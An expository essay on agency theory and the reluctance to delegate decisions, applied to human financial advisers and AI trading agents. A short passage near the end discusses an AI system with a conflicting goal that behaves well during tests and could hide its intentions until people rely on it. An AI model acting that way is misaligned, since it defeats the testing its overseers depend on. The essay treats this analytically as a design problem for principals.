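# Why people resist delegating decisions whose consequences they bear, to human agents and to AI

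## Delegating a decision while keeping its consequences

In economics and law, delegation means handing a decision to someone else. The person who hands it over is the principal, and whoever then decides is the agent. The principal usually still bears the consequences. For example, a patient lives with the operation the surgeon chose, and shareholders lose money when managers buy the wrong company. People sometimes dislike this arrangement, but they also delegate decisions they would have done better to keep. Claims that people resist delegating therefore need evidence, although writers on the subject often take the dislike for granted.

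A saver who wants to invest $10,000 from a bank account can pick the funds alone, ask an adviser and then pick, or let the adviser move the money. Since May 2026, customers of the American brokerage Robinhood have also been able to connect an AI agent (software that uses an AI model to take actions for a user) to a separate account and let it buy and sell shares there (Robinhood, 2026). The authority to choose the investments is a decision right. Delegation transfers this right to the adviser or AI agent, whereas a saver who only takes advice keeps it, however closely they follow the advice.

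American rules for human brokers make the same distinction. A broker needs the customer's written authorisation and the firm's approval to trade without first consulting the customer. *Discretionary Trading*, a notice from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes a Florida representative who discussed a general strategy with three customers and then placed 14 trades without asking about each one. FINRA fined and suspended the representative because discussing the strategy had not given the representative authority to decide on the trades.

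The same AI agent can advise a customer or decide for them, depending on how it is set up. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that customers can review what the agent is about to do, but that an agent instructed to act without approval can place trades with no confirmation. The first setting is close to advice and the second is delegation. Robinhood tells customers who use an AI agent that "all investment decisions are yours." That is inaccurate for the second setting, where the agent chooses the trades, but the customer still bears the losses because they must "assume all risk" for the agent's orders. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) compared the published terms of five trading platforms and found that all five put the risk of a bad investment decision on the customer.

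Approval can also be a formality, as when a saver taps "approve" on forty orders a day without reading them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the extreme case, in which a human without real control is included only to absorb liability.

People delegate decisions mostly because someone else knows more. Jensen and Meckling (1992), following the economist Friedrich Hayek, argued that the authority to decide should sit with whoever has the knowledge the decision needs, and an adviser may know a good deal about funds that the saver does not. The difficulty is that the adviser has this knowledge but the saver bears any loss. Fama and Jensen (1983) traced agency problems to this separation of deciding from risk-bearing, though they also thought the separation survives in large organisations partly because specialisation has benefits.

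One such problem is the agent's bias, the gap between the choice the agent prefers and the one that is best for the principal. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the American securities regulator, notes that advisers commonly earn fees from clients, commissions on transactions, or both. An adviser paid by commission gains from a trade even if the client did not need it.

The saver may never find out whether the adviser studied the funds or picked them in a hurry. The account fell by $600, but markets also fall by themselves. If luck played no part, the saver could work out the adviser's conduct from the result. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called this problem hidden action, where the principal cannot see what the agent does, and distinguished it from hidden information. Hidden action leads to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost and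 conduct is hard to observe. The term comes from fire insurance, which makes policyholders less cautious. Under hidden information, the saver may watch every trade and still not know whether it was the right one, because the adviser has learned something about the fund that the saver has not. An AI agent's activity feed helps much more with hidden action than with hidden information.

### Skin in the game

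A decision-maker has skin in the game if they also lose when the decision is bad. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, made this a moral rule that anyone whose action might harm others should have to bear some damage too. They cite Hammurabi's code, about 3,800 years old, under which a builder was put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder always knows more about the house than the client or the inspector does, and the foundation is the best place to hide cut corners.

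The penalty need not be literal. Losing money or reputation is enough, provided the loss hurts enough to deter. People also don't always have to use what they sell. The maker of a cancer drug, for example, need not take it while healthy. Having a stake discourages carelessness and cheating, and over time it also removes people who are bad at the job, much as crashes eventually remove reckless drivers from the road.

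The "tail events" of the title are rare, very large losses, and they are where an agent without a stake does most damage. Suppose an adviser takes 20% of each year's gains, pays nothing towards losses, and keeps the client until the first losing year. Strategy A gains $150 in six years out of ten and loses $100 in the other four, so the saver makes $50 in an average year before fees. Strategy B gains $100 in nine years out of ten and loses $1,500 in the tenth, which costs the saver $60 in an average year. In Taleb and Sandis's model the adviser's expected pay is roughly

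γ × E⁺ × F⁺ / (1 − F⁺),

where γ is the adviser's share, E⁺ the average gain in a good year and F⁺ the chance of a good year. The last fraction is the number of good years the adviser can expect before the first bad one: 1.5 under A and nine under B. Strategy A therefore brings the adviser $45 and strategy B $180. The adviser earns four times as much by losing the saver's money, and for most of that time the record looks better too.

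Taleb and Sandis call their rule necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. They concede that overconfident chief executives may take more risk because they have their own money in the firm. The claim that the rule is necessary also looks too strong. Arrow thought the physician and patient an almost perfect example of agent and principal, yet the physician's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers. Malpractice liability covers some failures, and for the rest Arrow pointed to reputation and to professional ethics absorbed in training. Reputation counts as a stake on Taleb and Sandis's account, but conscience is hard to fit into it. Their essay also argues about how people ought to deal with one another, and it offers no evidence that savers check what their advisers have at risk.

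A stake in the outcome can be used to argue for keeping a decision or for delegating it. Savers have a reason to keep a decision about their own $10,000, because they will take care over it. But if the agent has a stake, that is a reason to trust the agent with the decision. Taleb and Sandis mean the agent's stake when they imagine a buyer offering, "I buy your goods if you use them".

A saver's stake is a reason to keep the decision only when the available agents care less about the outcome, and by enough to outweigh what they know. Having $10,000 at risk gives the saver a motive to choose well but not the skill to do so, and a saver who cares a great deal about the money may want a more skilled agent for that reason. If an adviser puts enough personal savings into the same funds that a loss would hurt, the saver has much less reason to keep the decision, even though the saver's own $10,000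 is still at risk. An AI agent has no savings to invest, so any stake on its side has to belong to a company, such as the model's developer or the broker.

### Three explanations of reluctance

The simplest explanation for a saver's refusal to delegate is expected harm, because the agent may choose badly or disloyally. In February 2026, according to Finder, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde was supposed to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but instead sent everything it held, which the bot itself reported as about a quarter of a million dollars. The bot made a mistake and gained nothing from it, whereas an adviser who trades excessively in a client's account to earn commissions may be competent but disloyal. Either way, the saver expects to end up poorer, and on this explanation that is the only reason for refusing.

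The saver may instead value making the decision personally, apart from its results. The control premium is the expected money a person gives up to keep a decision. If the saver expects to earn $400 alone and $450 through the adviser after fees, but still keeps the decision, the control premium is $50. In money terms, this is under-delegation, which means keeping a decision despite expecting to earn more by handing it over. Whether it is also a mistake depends on whether deciding personally was worth at least $50 to the saver, which the account balance can't show.

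Responsibility is a further reason, but it can make people either more or less willing to delegate. Steffel and Williams, in *Delegating Decisions*, rely on a distinction between disappointment, which people feel when a choice turns out badly, whoever made it, and regret, which they feel when they were also at fault. Handing the $10,000 to an adviser may spare the saver regret without changing the chance of disappointment. A different saver, investing for a child's education, may feel that a parent should take responsibility for the decision and refuse to delegate it. The explanation therefore predicts that people will care who is responsible for the result when the expected money is equal, but not whether they will be reluctant to delegate. Unless researchers specify in advance whether people want to keep responsibility or shed it, they can fit the explanation to any finding.

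A refusal alone fits all of these explanations, and one saver may have several of these motives at once. The explanations predict different behavior only when something about the situation changes.

| What changes | Expected harm | Taste for control | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent improves | Reluctance ends once the agent's expected result, after fees, beats the principal's own | Reluctance continues until the agent's lead exceeds the control premium | Little change, unless a better agent also takes more of the blame |
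| The stakes rise | A better agent becomes more attractive, a worse one less | Reluctance fades if the premium is a fixed sum, and persists if it grows with the decision | People who want to shed responsibility delegate more; people who want to keep it delegate less |
| The outcome falls on someone else | Reluctance falls if the decider is selfish, and otherwise stays put | Reluctance persists if deciding is itself the attraction, and falls if the wish is to run one's own affairs | Fear of blame favours delegation; a sense of duty favours keeping the decision |
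| The agent must pay for losses | Reluctance falls | Little change | Reluctance to delegate falls among people who want to shed blame, if payment also shifts it |

People's motives for keeping or delegating a decision are easiest to separate when the agent decides exactly as well as they do and charges no fee. In that case, a saver who worries only about harm should be indifferent, while one who values control keeps the decision and one who dreads regret delegates it.

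Reluctance to delegate when stakes are high is weak evidence of how much people value control. Suppose a saver would pay a fixed $80 to keep control, and an adviser would earn 0.5% more than the saver. On $10,000 the adviser's advantage is worth $50, so the saver keeps the decision. On $100,000 it is worth $500, so the saver should delegate. A saver who instead becomes more reluctant as the sum grows might have a control premium that grows too. But the saver might also dislike risk and find the adviser's results less predictable, in which case fear of harm is enough to explain the reluctance.

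When the outcome falls on someone else, the decider is, strictly speaking, no longer a principal. This case is useful because the decider faces no personal loss but still makes the choice and can be blamed for it.

Compensation and blame also need to be considered separately, because one can occur without the other. If an insurer refunds the $10,000 and nobody admits fault, a saver who feared the loss should relax, while one who feared having chosen wrongly has gained little. If the adviser's firm publicly accepts the fault but pays nothing, the second saver should be relieved and the first should gain little. The harm explanation is further complicated because the threat of having to pay disciplines a disloyal adviser more than an incompetent one, although a refund repairs the damage from either.

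### What each kind of evidence can show

Arrow observed that economic theory serves both as advice on how to write contracts and as an attempt to explain what people do. Formal models can establish when a principal gains by delegating, given certain assumptions, but not that actual savers reason that way. The models of Arrow's day also left out social rewards and penalties almost entirely.

Experiments come closest to the comparisons in the table, because a researcher can fix the agent's quality, change only who bears the loss, and count how many people delegate the decision. But experiments are artificial, since the sums tend to be small and the agent is often a stranger whom the participant will never meet again. Field data involve real savings, but people who hire advisers differ from people who do not, and the effects of an adviser's skill, fees and manner are hard to separate. For example,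 a saver who doesn't hire an adviser may distrust the adviser or may just dislike the fee.

Surveys record what people say they would delegate. For example, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) presented 289 American adults with 45 everyday and work scenarios, and distinguished how much of a task the AI should carry out from who should have final authority. This is more careful than asking whether people "trust AI", but the answers had no financial consequences. Usage records can show what people actually delegate. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) used an interface in which people could either perform an operation themselves or pass it to an AI agent. Each handover left a record, but these records don't show why people delegated.

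Legal cases and contracts determine who bears a financial loss, and therefore whether the agent had a stake in the decision. They are poor evidence of how often people delegate or why, because courts see only the arrangements that led to disputes someone thought worth the cost of suing over.

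## Economic theory: when to hand a decision to a human agent

In economic theory, a saver should delegate if the adviser's knowledge and time are worth more than the fee plus whatever the saver loses because the adviser wants something different. Most of the theory is about this loss, whose size depends on what the saver can observe and whether the saver can promise not to interfere.

### Agency costs

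In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling called these losses agency costs, now the usual term. They defined them as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal (bonding), and the residual loss because the agent's decisions still differ from the best ones for the principal. Suppose the saver pays $100 a year for someone to check the adviser's trades, and the adviser spends $50 on an audit. The trades still earn $150 less than an equally knowledgeable but perfectly loyal adviser would have made. Agency costs come to $300. If the loyal adviser would have earned the saver $500 more than the saver could earn alone, $200 is left to pay for the real adviser's work.

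The useful comparison for a saver is between a real adviser's results and the saver's own. A saver who instead compares real advisers with a perfectly loyal one, whom nobody can hire, will always find a reason to refuse. It is also not worth removing every agency cost, since spending a second $100 on checking the adviser is a waste if it recovers only $30.

Jensen and Meckling's own example was a founder who sells shares. A founder who owns the whole company pays the full price of an unnecessarily grand office, but after selling 90% of the shares pays only ten cents of each dollar and has more reason to want the office. Buyers who foresee this pay less for the shares, so the founder ends up bearing the cost and may welcome audits and restrictions that reassure the buyers. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) summarises the other side of agency theory, that delegation saves the principal's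 attention.

### Giving the agent a share of the result

One remedy for hidden action is to tie the adviser's pay to the result, which the saver can see. But the result also depends on luck, so the adviser takes on risk, and an adviser who dislikes risk wants compensation for it. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) analyses this problem and shows that any further evidence about the adviser's effort, however imperfect, can improve the contract. For example, the saver can base pay on performance relative to the market, which removes some of the luck.

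A simple version of the problem, which rests on later work by Holmström and Paul Milgrom, gives an exact answer. The adviser receives a fixed fee plus a share of the result, and the share covers losses as well as gains. The best share is

1 / (1 + r × c × σ²).

Here r measures how much the adviser dislikes risk. A gamble with variance v is worth r × v / 2 less to the adviser than its average. The cost of effort depends on c. Work that adds e dollars to the expected result costs the adviser c × e² / 2, so each further dollar is harder to add than the last. The variance of the luck is σ², and σ is the luck's typical size in dollars.

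Suppose luck typically moves the saver's $10,000 account by $1,000 in a year, c is 0.002 and r is 0.0005. Then r × c × σ² is 1, and the best share is one half. The adviser works until another dollar of expected gain would take 50 cents' worth of effort, which happens when the expected gain is $250. For the adviser, that work is as unpleasant as losing $62.50, and so is carrying half of the luck. The adviser's half of the gain, $125, covers both exactly, so the fixed fee is zero and the saver keeps the other $125.

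An adviser who bears the whole result works twice as hard and adds $500, but the effort costs the adviser $250 and the risk another $250. The adviser therefore needs the entire $500 to accept these terms, which leaves nothing for the saver. In this example, a flat fee also leaves the saver with nothing, because an adviser with no stake in the result does no work.

Taleb and Sandis's rule leaves out this cost of skin in the game. If the adviser didn't mind risk, r would be zero and the best share would be 100%. The adviser could then buy the account's uncertain result from the saver for a fixed sum, and moral hazard would disappear. If luck were twice as large, the best share would fall to 20% and the saver would be left with $50. A stake therefore works best where results mostly reflect the agent's effort, which they don't in fund-picking. The formula understates the case for a stake in one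 respect, because it counts only the effort that a stake encourages and not the protection against rare, very large losses.

Nobody can look up r and c for a particular adviser, so the formula is more useful for showing the direction of their effects than for setting a fee.

### When the agent knows more

An adviser may work hard and still choose something the saver would not have wanted. Economists usually study this problem with a deliberately simple example. Suppose the right share of the account to put in stocks is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The adviser knows the right share and the saver doesn't. The saver's loss is the square of the error, so an error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04 and an error of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.16. The adviser earns more from stocks than from bonds and always prefers a share that is too high by b, the agent's bias.

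A saver who decides alone does best to choose 0.5, and loses 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. If the adviser decides, the share is always too high by b, and the saver loses b². Delegation is therefore better when b² is below 1/12, or b is below about 0.29.

The saver should delegate even to an adviser with a bias of 0.25, who would put 75% of the account in stocks when the right share was 50%, because an uninformed saver makes errors of about the same size, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In general, the threshold is the standard deviation of the right share given what the saver already knows. For a saver who knows that the right share lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it falls to about 0.06. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) notes that people already delegate despite such disagreements when they use financial advisers whose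 fees they would rather not pay, and doctors who spend less time on them than they would like.

Instead of delegating, the saver could ask the adviser for the right share and then decide, but the adviser will anticipate how the saver will use the answer. If the saver believes every report, an adviser with a bias of 0.2 will report a number 0.2 too high. If the saver subtracts 0.2, the adviser will add 0.4. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium the adviser reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

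In this example, each range is 4b longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.2, there is room for two ranges, from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 1. The saver chooses 0.05 after hearing "low" and 0.55 after hearing "high". When the right share is exactly 0.1, the adviser would like 0.3, which is equally far from both choices, and so has nothing to gain by lying. The saver's average loss is 0.061, compared with 0.083 without advice and 0.04 if the adviser decides. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the saver learns nothing from the adviser's reports.

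The economist Wouter Dessein compared the two arrangements in 2002. *Optimal limited authority for principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) restates his result that, in the uniform case, full delegation beats advice whenever the bias is small enough for advice to convey anything. The table shows the saver's average loss at three levels of bias. In the last row, the adviser decides but can choose a share of at most 1 − b.

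| Arrangement | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Adviser reports, saver decides | 0.016 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Adviser decides | 0.0025 | 0.040 | 0.123 |
| Adviser decides, up to the maximum | 0.0023 | 0.029 | 0.065 |

The adviser has the same knowledge and bias in every row, but the rows differ in whether the saver can use the adviser's honesty against the adviser. Suppose an adviser with a bias of 0.2 and full authority chooses 0.7. The saver can work out that the right share was 0.5 and will want to change the choice to that. An adviser who expects this correction will stop making choices that reveal the right share so clearly, and the saver will again get poor advice. Full delegation therefore has an advantage only if the saver can commit to leaving the choice alone.

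That commitment is hard to make, because a person who delegates a decision can usually take it back. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) modelled a principal who can always overrule but deals with one agent after another. Overruling improves the current decision but leads every later agent to give worse information, so a patient principal refrains. A saver who hires one adviser once doesn't have this reason to avoid overruling.

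#### Limits on the agent

A principal can also delegate within limits. In Holmström's later work, published in 1984, the principal chooses which decisions the agent may take. In the example, the best rule for a bias of 0.2 lets the adviser choose any share up to 0.8. The adviser still picks a share 0.2 too high when the right share is low, but can no longer do so when the right share is close to 1. This lowers the loss from 0.04 to 0.029.

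With such a maximum, delegating beats deciding alone for any bias below 0.5, rather than only below 0.29. A saver whose adviser has a bias of 0.35 should refuse to delegate fully but should agree to delegate with a maximum share of 0.65. The decision is therefore often about what limits to set rather than whether to delegate. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) found that letting the agent choose within a single range is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

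The saver can also keep the decision but limit their own options in advance. Kolotilin and colleagues studied a principal who rules out most options, listens to the agent, and then chooses among those that remain. Their example is a university that commits to either granting tenure or dismissing the candidate, so it can't respond to a department's glowing report with a small pay rise. For a saver whose adviser has a bias of 0.2, the best set of options contains only two portfolios, with 29% or 71% in stocks. The adviser truthfully reports which one they prefer, and the saver has no reason to disagree. The average loss is 0.039, very slightly less than under full delegation. A person who restricts their options first may therefore do as well by keeping a decision as by delegating it.

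*Informational control and organizational design* shows that Dessein's ranking can also reverse when the principal can restrict how precise the expert's information is. Suppose the adviser with a bias of 0.2 could learn only whether the right share was above or below one half. The adviser would report this truthfully, because the saver's two responses, 0.25 and 0.75, are too far apart for a lie to help. The average loss would be 0.021, the lowest so far, so an adviser who knows less can be more useful. However, savers can rarely control what their advisers know.

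The result also depends on the assumption of a uniform distribution. If low shares are much more likely than high ones, an uninformed saver can already make a good guess at the right share, and Alonso and Matouschek's 2004 analysis gives conditions under which no set of limits makes delegation worthwhile. As Herrmann and colleagues point out, these models assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which real savers seldom do.

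#### How people use the choice

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that advisers lie whenever lying benefits them. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) tested a related problem with 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam. A manager had to choose one of three projects, and only the worker knew which was best. Their interests agreed in three of the four possible situations and conflicted in the fourth. The manager could either ask the worker for a message and then decide, or let the worker choose from a set of projects the manager had approved.

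Managers kept the decision 63% of the time when the chance of conflict was 25%, and 71% of the time when it was 60%. This was not clearly a mistake. The theory for this game does not consistently favour delegation. When the experimenters imposed each arrangement in turn, managers earned significantly more by keeping the decision at the middle level of conflict, with no significant difference at the other two levels. Workers mostly told the truth when interests agreed, but when interests conflicted, they admitted the conflict or declined to advise in at most 12% of cases.

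Managers who delegated allowed fewer projects when conflict was greater. In the earlier rounds where they had to delegate, they permitted an average of 2.6 of the three projects at the lowest level of conflict and 1.7 at the highest. They seem to have understood the reason for limiting an agent's choices better than the number who delegated would suggest.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also describe a 2012 experiment by Lai and Lim that included a game in which managers should have delegated, but many kept the decision. Lai and Lim explained this by suggesting that these managers expected workers to be less than fully strategic and so to reveal useful information. If so, the managers were judging how good the advice would be, and their refusal to delegate is only weak evidence of a taste for control.

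### Formal and real authority

The discussion so far has assumed that the adviser already knows the right answer. Often an agent has to look for it, and will search less if someone else is likely to overrule the result. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds its theory around this problem, distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A principal who knows too little to judge a proposal will approve it, because the alternatives might be worse. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal keeps the formal right to refuse.

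Suppose the owner of a small chain of shops needs a site for a new shop. The best site would be worth $100,000 to the owner. The manager's favourite, which is close to the manager's home, would be worth $60,000 on average. Some of the other sites would lose so much money that neither the owner nor the manager would pick a site blindly.

If the owner keeps the decision, both of them search. Suppose the owner has a 30% chance of identifying the best site, and the manager, who may be overruled, has a 50% chance of identifying a favourite. The owner's search yields $30,000 on average. The manager's proposal, used only when the owner finds nothing, adds an average of $21,000, for a total of $51,000. In 35% of cases, the owner finds nothing and approves the manager's favourite.

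If the owner hands over the decision, the manager has more reason to search and the owner has less. Suppose the manager's chance of success rises to 90% and the owner's falls to 10%. The owner then expects $55,000, nearly all of it from the manager's favourite, and saves some time. But if the manager's chance rises only to 70%, the owner expects about $45,000 and should have kept the decision. Delegation is worthwhile only if the agent works enough harder once nobody can overrule the choice.

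The model assumes that the agent dislikes financial risk too much to respond to a share of the profit. This is the extreme case of the earlier formula, where r is so large that the best share is zero. Authority then replaces pay as a way to encourage effort. When Aghion and Tirole relaxed this assumption about risk, higher pay for good results increased the agent's real authority, because a principal who expects better proposals checks fewer of them.

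Real authority also moves to the agent when the principal is busy or in a hurry. In one extension, a product will soon be obsolete and each week the principal spends checking the proposal is a week of lost sales, so the principal checks less carefully when the product's life is shorter. For the same reason, the saver who taps "approve" on forty orders a day without reading them may be acting sensibly, if the mistakes they would catch aren't worth the time spent checking.

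Aghion and Tirole also consider an arrangement between keeping a decision and delegating it, in which the agent acts first and the principal can reverse the decision at a cost. If breaking the lease on the new shop costs $20,000, the owner will accept a site that is $10,000 worse than the best one and cancel a site that is $50,000 worse. The manager keeps enough freedom to make searching worthwhile, and the owner has some protection against the worst choices.

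### Do higher stakes justify keeping control?

High stakes alone don't justify refusing to delegate, though they are a natural reason to give. In the stocks example with a bias of 0.2, suppose the saver loses $833 on average when deciding alone and $400 when the adviser decides. On an account ten times as large, the losses are $8,333 and $4,000. The adviser's bias costs ten times as much, but so does the saver's ignorance. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the bias threshold at 0.29, and the saver gains more by delegating when the account is larger.

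Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, note that standard models treat a decision right purely as a means to an outcome. They measured an additional value that people place on control itself, and it rose with the stake. If it rises in exact proportion to the stake, it lowers the threshold by the same amount for every account, so the saver becomes more reluctant to delegate but no more reluctant about large decisions than about small ones.

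The size of the stake matters only if some costs or benefits of delegating grow faster with it than others. The saver's time is the simplest example. Suppose delegating saves $20 worth of time but loses 2% of the stake because the adviser chooses worse. At $1,000 the loss equals the time saved, so the saver should delegate below that amount and decide personally above it. This is a sound argument for keeping large decisions, but it assumes that the adviser chooses worse than the saver. If the adviser's choices instead gain 2% of the stake and hiring the adviser takes $20 worth of time, the saver should decide personally below $1,000 and delegate above it.

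In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with more at stake investigates more, and the agent, expecting more interference, searches less. A higher stake therefore increases both what the principal loses by giving up control and what the principal loses by keeping it, and which effect is larger has no general answer in the model. Aghion and Tirole get a clearer prediction when they hold both parties' efforts fixed and ask which decisions an employer should give up to make a job attractive. The answer depends on the employer's stake relative to the employee's, so doubling both stakes doesn't change it. Employers leave clothing and hairstyles to employees, for example, because these matter little to the employer and a great deal to the employee.

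Risk aversion can also make large decisions different from small ones, because losing $100,000 may be more than ten times as bad as losing $10,000. When an adviser's bias is known, risk aversion favours delegating. An adviser whose choice is always 0.2 too high causes the same loss every time, whereas a saver who keeps the decision is sometimes nearly right and sometimes badly wrong. Kolotilin and colleagues found that the more a principal dislikes risk, the better full delegation compares with keeping a restricted decision. If the saver's loss rises with the fourth power of the error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, the loss in the example is 0.0016 under full delegation and about 0.0029 with the best pair of portfolios. The two were almost equal when the loss rose with the square of the error.

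The agent's risk aversion can also favour delegation. In *Delegation, Risk, and Project Scope*, Roider studied a risk-neutral owner and a risk-averse manager, and found that the owner may prefer to delegate only when the project is risky enough. To encourage effort, the owner has to expose the manager to the project's results, and a manager who can make safer choices finds that exposure easier to bear. But risk aversion favours keeping the decision when the agent is the less predictable of the two, for example because the principal can't tell how biased the agent is.

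Companies often let junior managers approve small investments and reserve large ones for their superiors. Alonso and Matouschek attribute this to the managers' bias rather than to the size of the stakes. Managers tend to want bigger projects than the owners do, so the useful limit is a maximum size. The same logic would require an adviser who earns too much from bonds to put a minimum share of the money in stocks. The limit belongs where the agent is most tempted to go too far, which may not be where the most money is at stake.

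The strongest argument that stakes matter is that an agent can lose only a limited amount. Suppose an adviser who has only $20,000 promises to take half of every gain and pay half of every loss on a saver's account. On a $100,000 account, the adviser considers a bet with an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $15,000. The adviser would gain $5,000 or lose $7,500, and so turns it down. On a $1 million account, the same bet is ten times as large. The adviser would gain $50,000 or owe $75,000, but could pay only $20,000. The bet is now worth $15,000 on average to the adviser and costs the saver $40,000 on average, even though the contract and the adviser's character are the same. An adviser with more than $50,000 to lose would have refused the larger bet too.

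## Economic theory: what changes when the agent is software

Economists usually assume that an adviser dislikes work and risk and wants money. None of this is obviously true of an AI agent that trades in a saver's account. Software therefore avoids some problems that make human agents costly, but the saver loses the usual ways of keeping an agent honest.

### Effort and testing

Hidden action matters less if the agent doesn't mind working. Most people dislike work, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*, but developers can try to design an AI agent that has no reason to shirk. If they succeed, the agent will work even for a flat fee, so the saver doesn't have to pay anyone for bearing part of the risk.

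But computing time costs money, and a developer may train an agent to use little of it. Such an agent could stop researching funds as early as a bored adviser would. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests AI models in a game where an agent pays for each query it makes, but the information mostly helps a teammate.

Software is also much easier to test. An AI agent can manage 300 simulated accounts before it touches the real one, which no human adviser would do. If it makes a serious mistake in one decision out of 100, it has only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. But the same tests would miss a mistake that happens once in 10,000 decisions 97% of the time. Testing therefore gives the least protection against the rare, very large losses that concerned Taleb and Sandis.

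An agent may also behave well only because someone is testing it. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses a principal whose AI system may have a conflicting goal and who can neither punish the system nor restrict its options. The principal can still run many tests and keep the system from knowing whether a given task is real. A disloyal system that pursues its own goal will then probably do so during a test and reveal itself, while one that holds back in case it is being tested will also hold back on real tasks. The method works even if the system has some clues about which tasks are real, but *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that a system able to tell the difference could hide its intentions until people rely on it. A test account full of invented companies, for example, would be easy to recognise.

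### Paying the operator

A share of the result can't motivate an AI agent, which has no wage, savings or career, but it can motivate the company that runs the agent.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model such an operator. It chooses which AI model to run and how much computing to spend on each task, and the client sees only the quality of the result. The moral hazard has moved from the agent to the operator. In their model, extra computing improves the result by less and less, and the operator receives a share of the result's value. If only one AI model is available, the best share for the client to offer is

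√τ,

where τ is the smallest share at which running the model is worth the operator's while.

With two models available, the share also has to be large enough to make the operator choose the better one. Suppose a perfect result is worth $100 to the client. A cheap model can deliver at most $50 of that and a better model at most $90, and τ is 0.01 for the cheap model and 0.04 for the better one. The best share for the client to offer is 20%. The operator then runs the better model and delivers $72, of which the client keeps $57.60. If the client offers 15% to save money, the operator switches to the cheap model without telling the client, who keeps only about $39.70.

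Many AI companies instead charge by the token, a small piece of text that an AI model reads or writes. Sreenivas and Larson note that this pricing rewards long answers to simple problems. But their alternative works only if the client can measure quality, and they calibrated their model on mathematics problems and exam questions, which have right answers. A saver's yearly return is a much poorer measure of how well an agent chose.

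An operator with 100,000 customers can spread risk better than a human adviser, and so accept a share of the losses more easily, only if good luck in some accounts offsets bad luck in others. Hadfield and Koh warn that the accounts may instead all go wrong together, because copies of the same AI agent may make the same mistake at the same time. They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse.

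### When the bias is unknown

The threshold for delegating to a human adviser assumed that the saver knew the adviser's bias. If the bias is uncertain, the expected loss from delegating in the stocks example is

(average bias)² + variance of the bias.

An AI agent may choose too large a share of stocks as often as too small a share, so that its average bias is zero. If its bias has a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.09. An uninformed saver who decides alone has an expected loss of only 0.083, and so should keep the decision even though the agent is right on average. An adviser who always chooses a share 0.25 too high would be a better agent, with a loss of 0.0625.

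He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, derive a more general condition for delegating to an agent whose average bias is zero. Their agent makes the same choice for everyone, so a user with unusual tastes loses more by delegating. Suppose the standard deviation of the bias is 0.25. An average saver loses 0.0625 (0.25²) by delegating and should delegate. A saver who wants 15 percentage points more in stocks than average loses a further 0.0225 (0.15²), for a total of 0.085, and should keep the decision.

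Their condition also accounts for the user's ability to learn more. In the $10,000 account example, an uninformed saver lost $833 on average. Suppose the saver could find the right share by spending an evening on research, and values that time at $300. An average saver should then delegate only if the agent would lose less than $300, which requires a standard deviation below about 0.17.

People who underestimate an agent's bias will delegate too much, and an improvement in the agent can then make them worse off. Suppose a saver believes the bias is half its true size. If the agent always chooses a share that is 0.6 too high, the saver believes the bias is 0.3, keeps the decision and loses 0.083. If the developer reduces the bias to 0.5, the saver believes it is 0.25, delegates and loses 0.25. In a January 2025 study of 300 Americans, He and colleagues found a misperception of this kind. In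 every problem, the participants' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was closer to what people chose than to what the model chose.

Whether testing helps depends on why the bias is uncertain. If the agent is always wrong by the same unknown amount, the saver can measure that amount in tests and subtract it from the agent's choices. A human adviser would expect the correction and exaggerate further to offset it, but an agent that doesn't react to corrections won't. If the bias changes from one decision to the next, tests can show that its standard deviation is 0.3 but can't reduce it.

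A cautious saver can also limit the agent's choices. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who knows the direction of the agent's bias and its largest possible size, but not how likely each answer is to be right. The rule designed for the largest possible bias gives the best protection in the worst case. But the saver has to know the direction of the bias, which is easier to guess for an adviser who earns commissions on stocks than for an AI agent.

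### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Herrmann and colleagues allow the principal to be uncertain about what the agent knows as well as what it values. They also consider what options the agent has.

In their framework, a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if the two have almost exactly the same values. After learning everything the agent believed and valued, the principal would have to agree with its ranking of any two options. The condition is this strict because it covers even the decisions on which the two disagree most. Delegating only one kind of decision requires much less agreement. A saver can sensibly let an AI agent choose between index funds without trusting it to decide whether to sell the house.

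Access to more options can justify delegating to an agent who is no wiser than the principal. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open or refuse each of three boxes of uncertain value. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two other boxes, which never contain a loss. Alice's boxes bring in 0.67 on average, and Bob's bring in 1.90. She would gain by delegating to him even if he charged 1 for each box.

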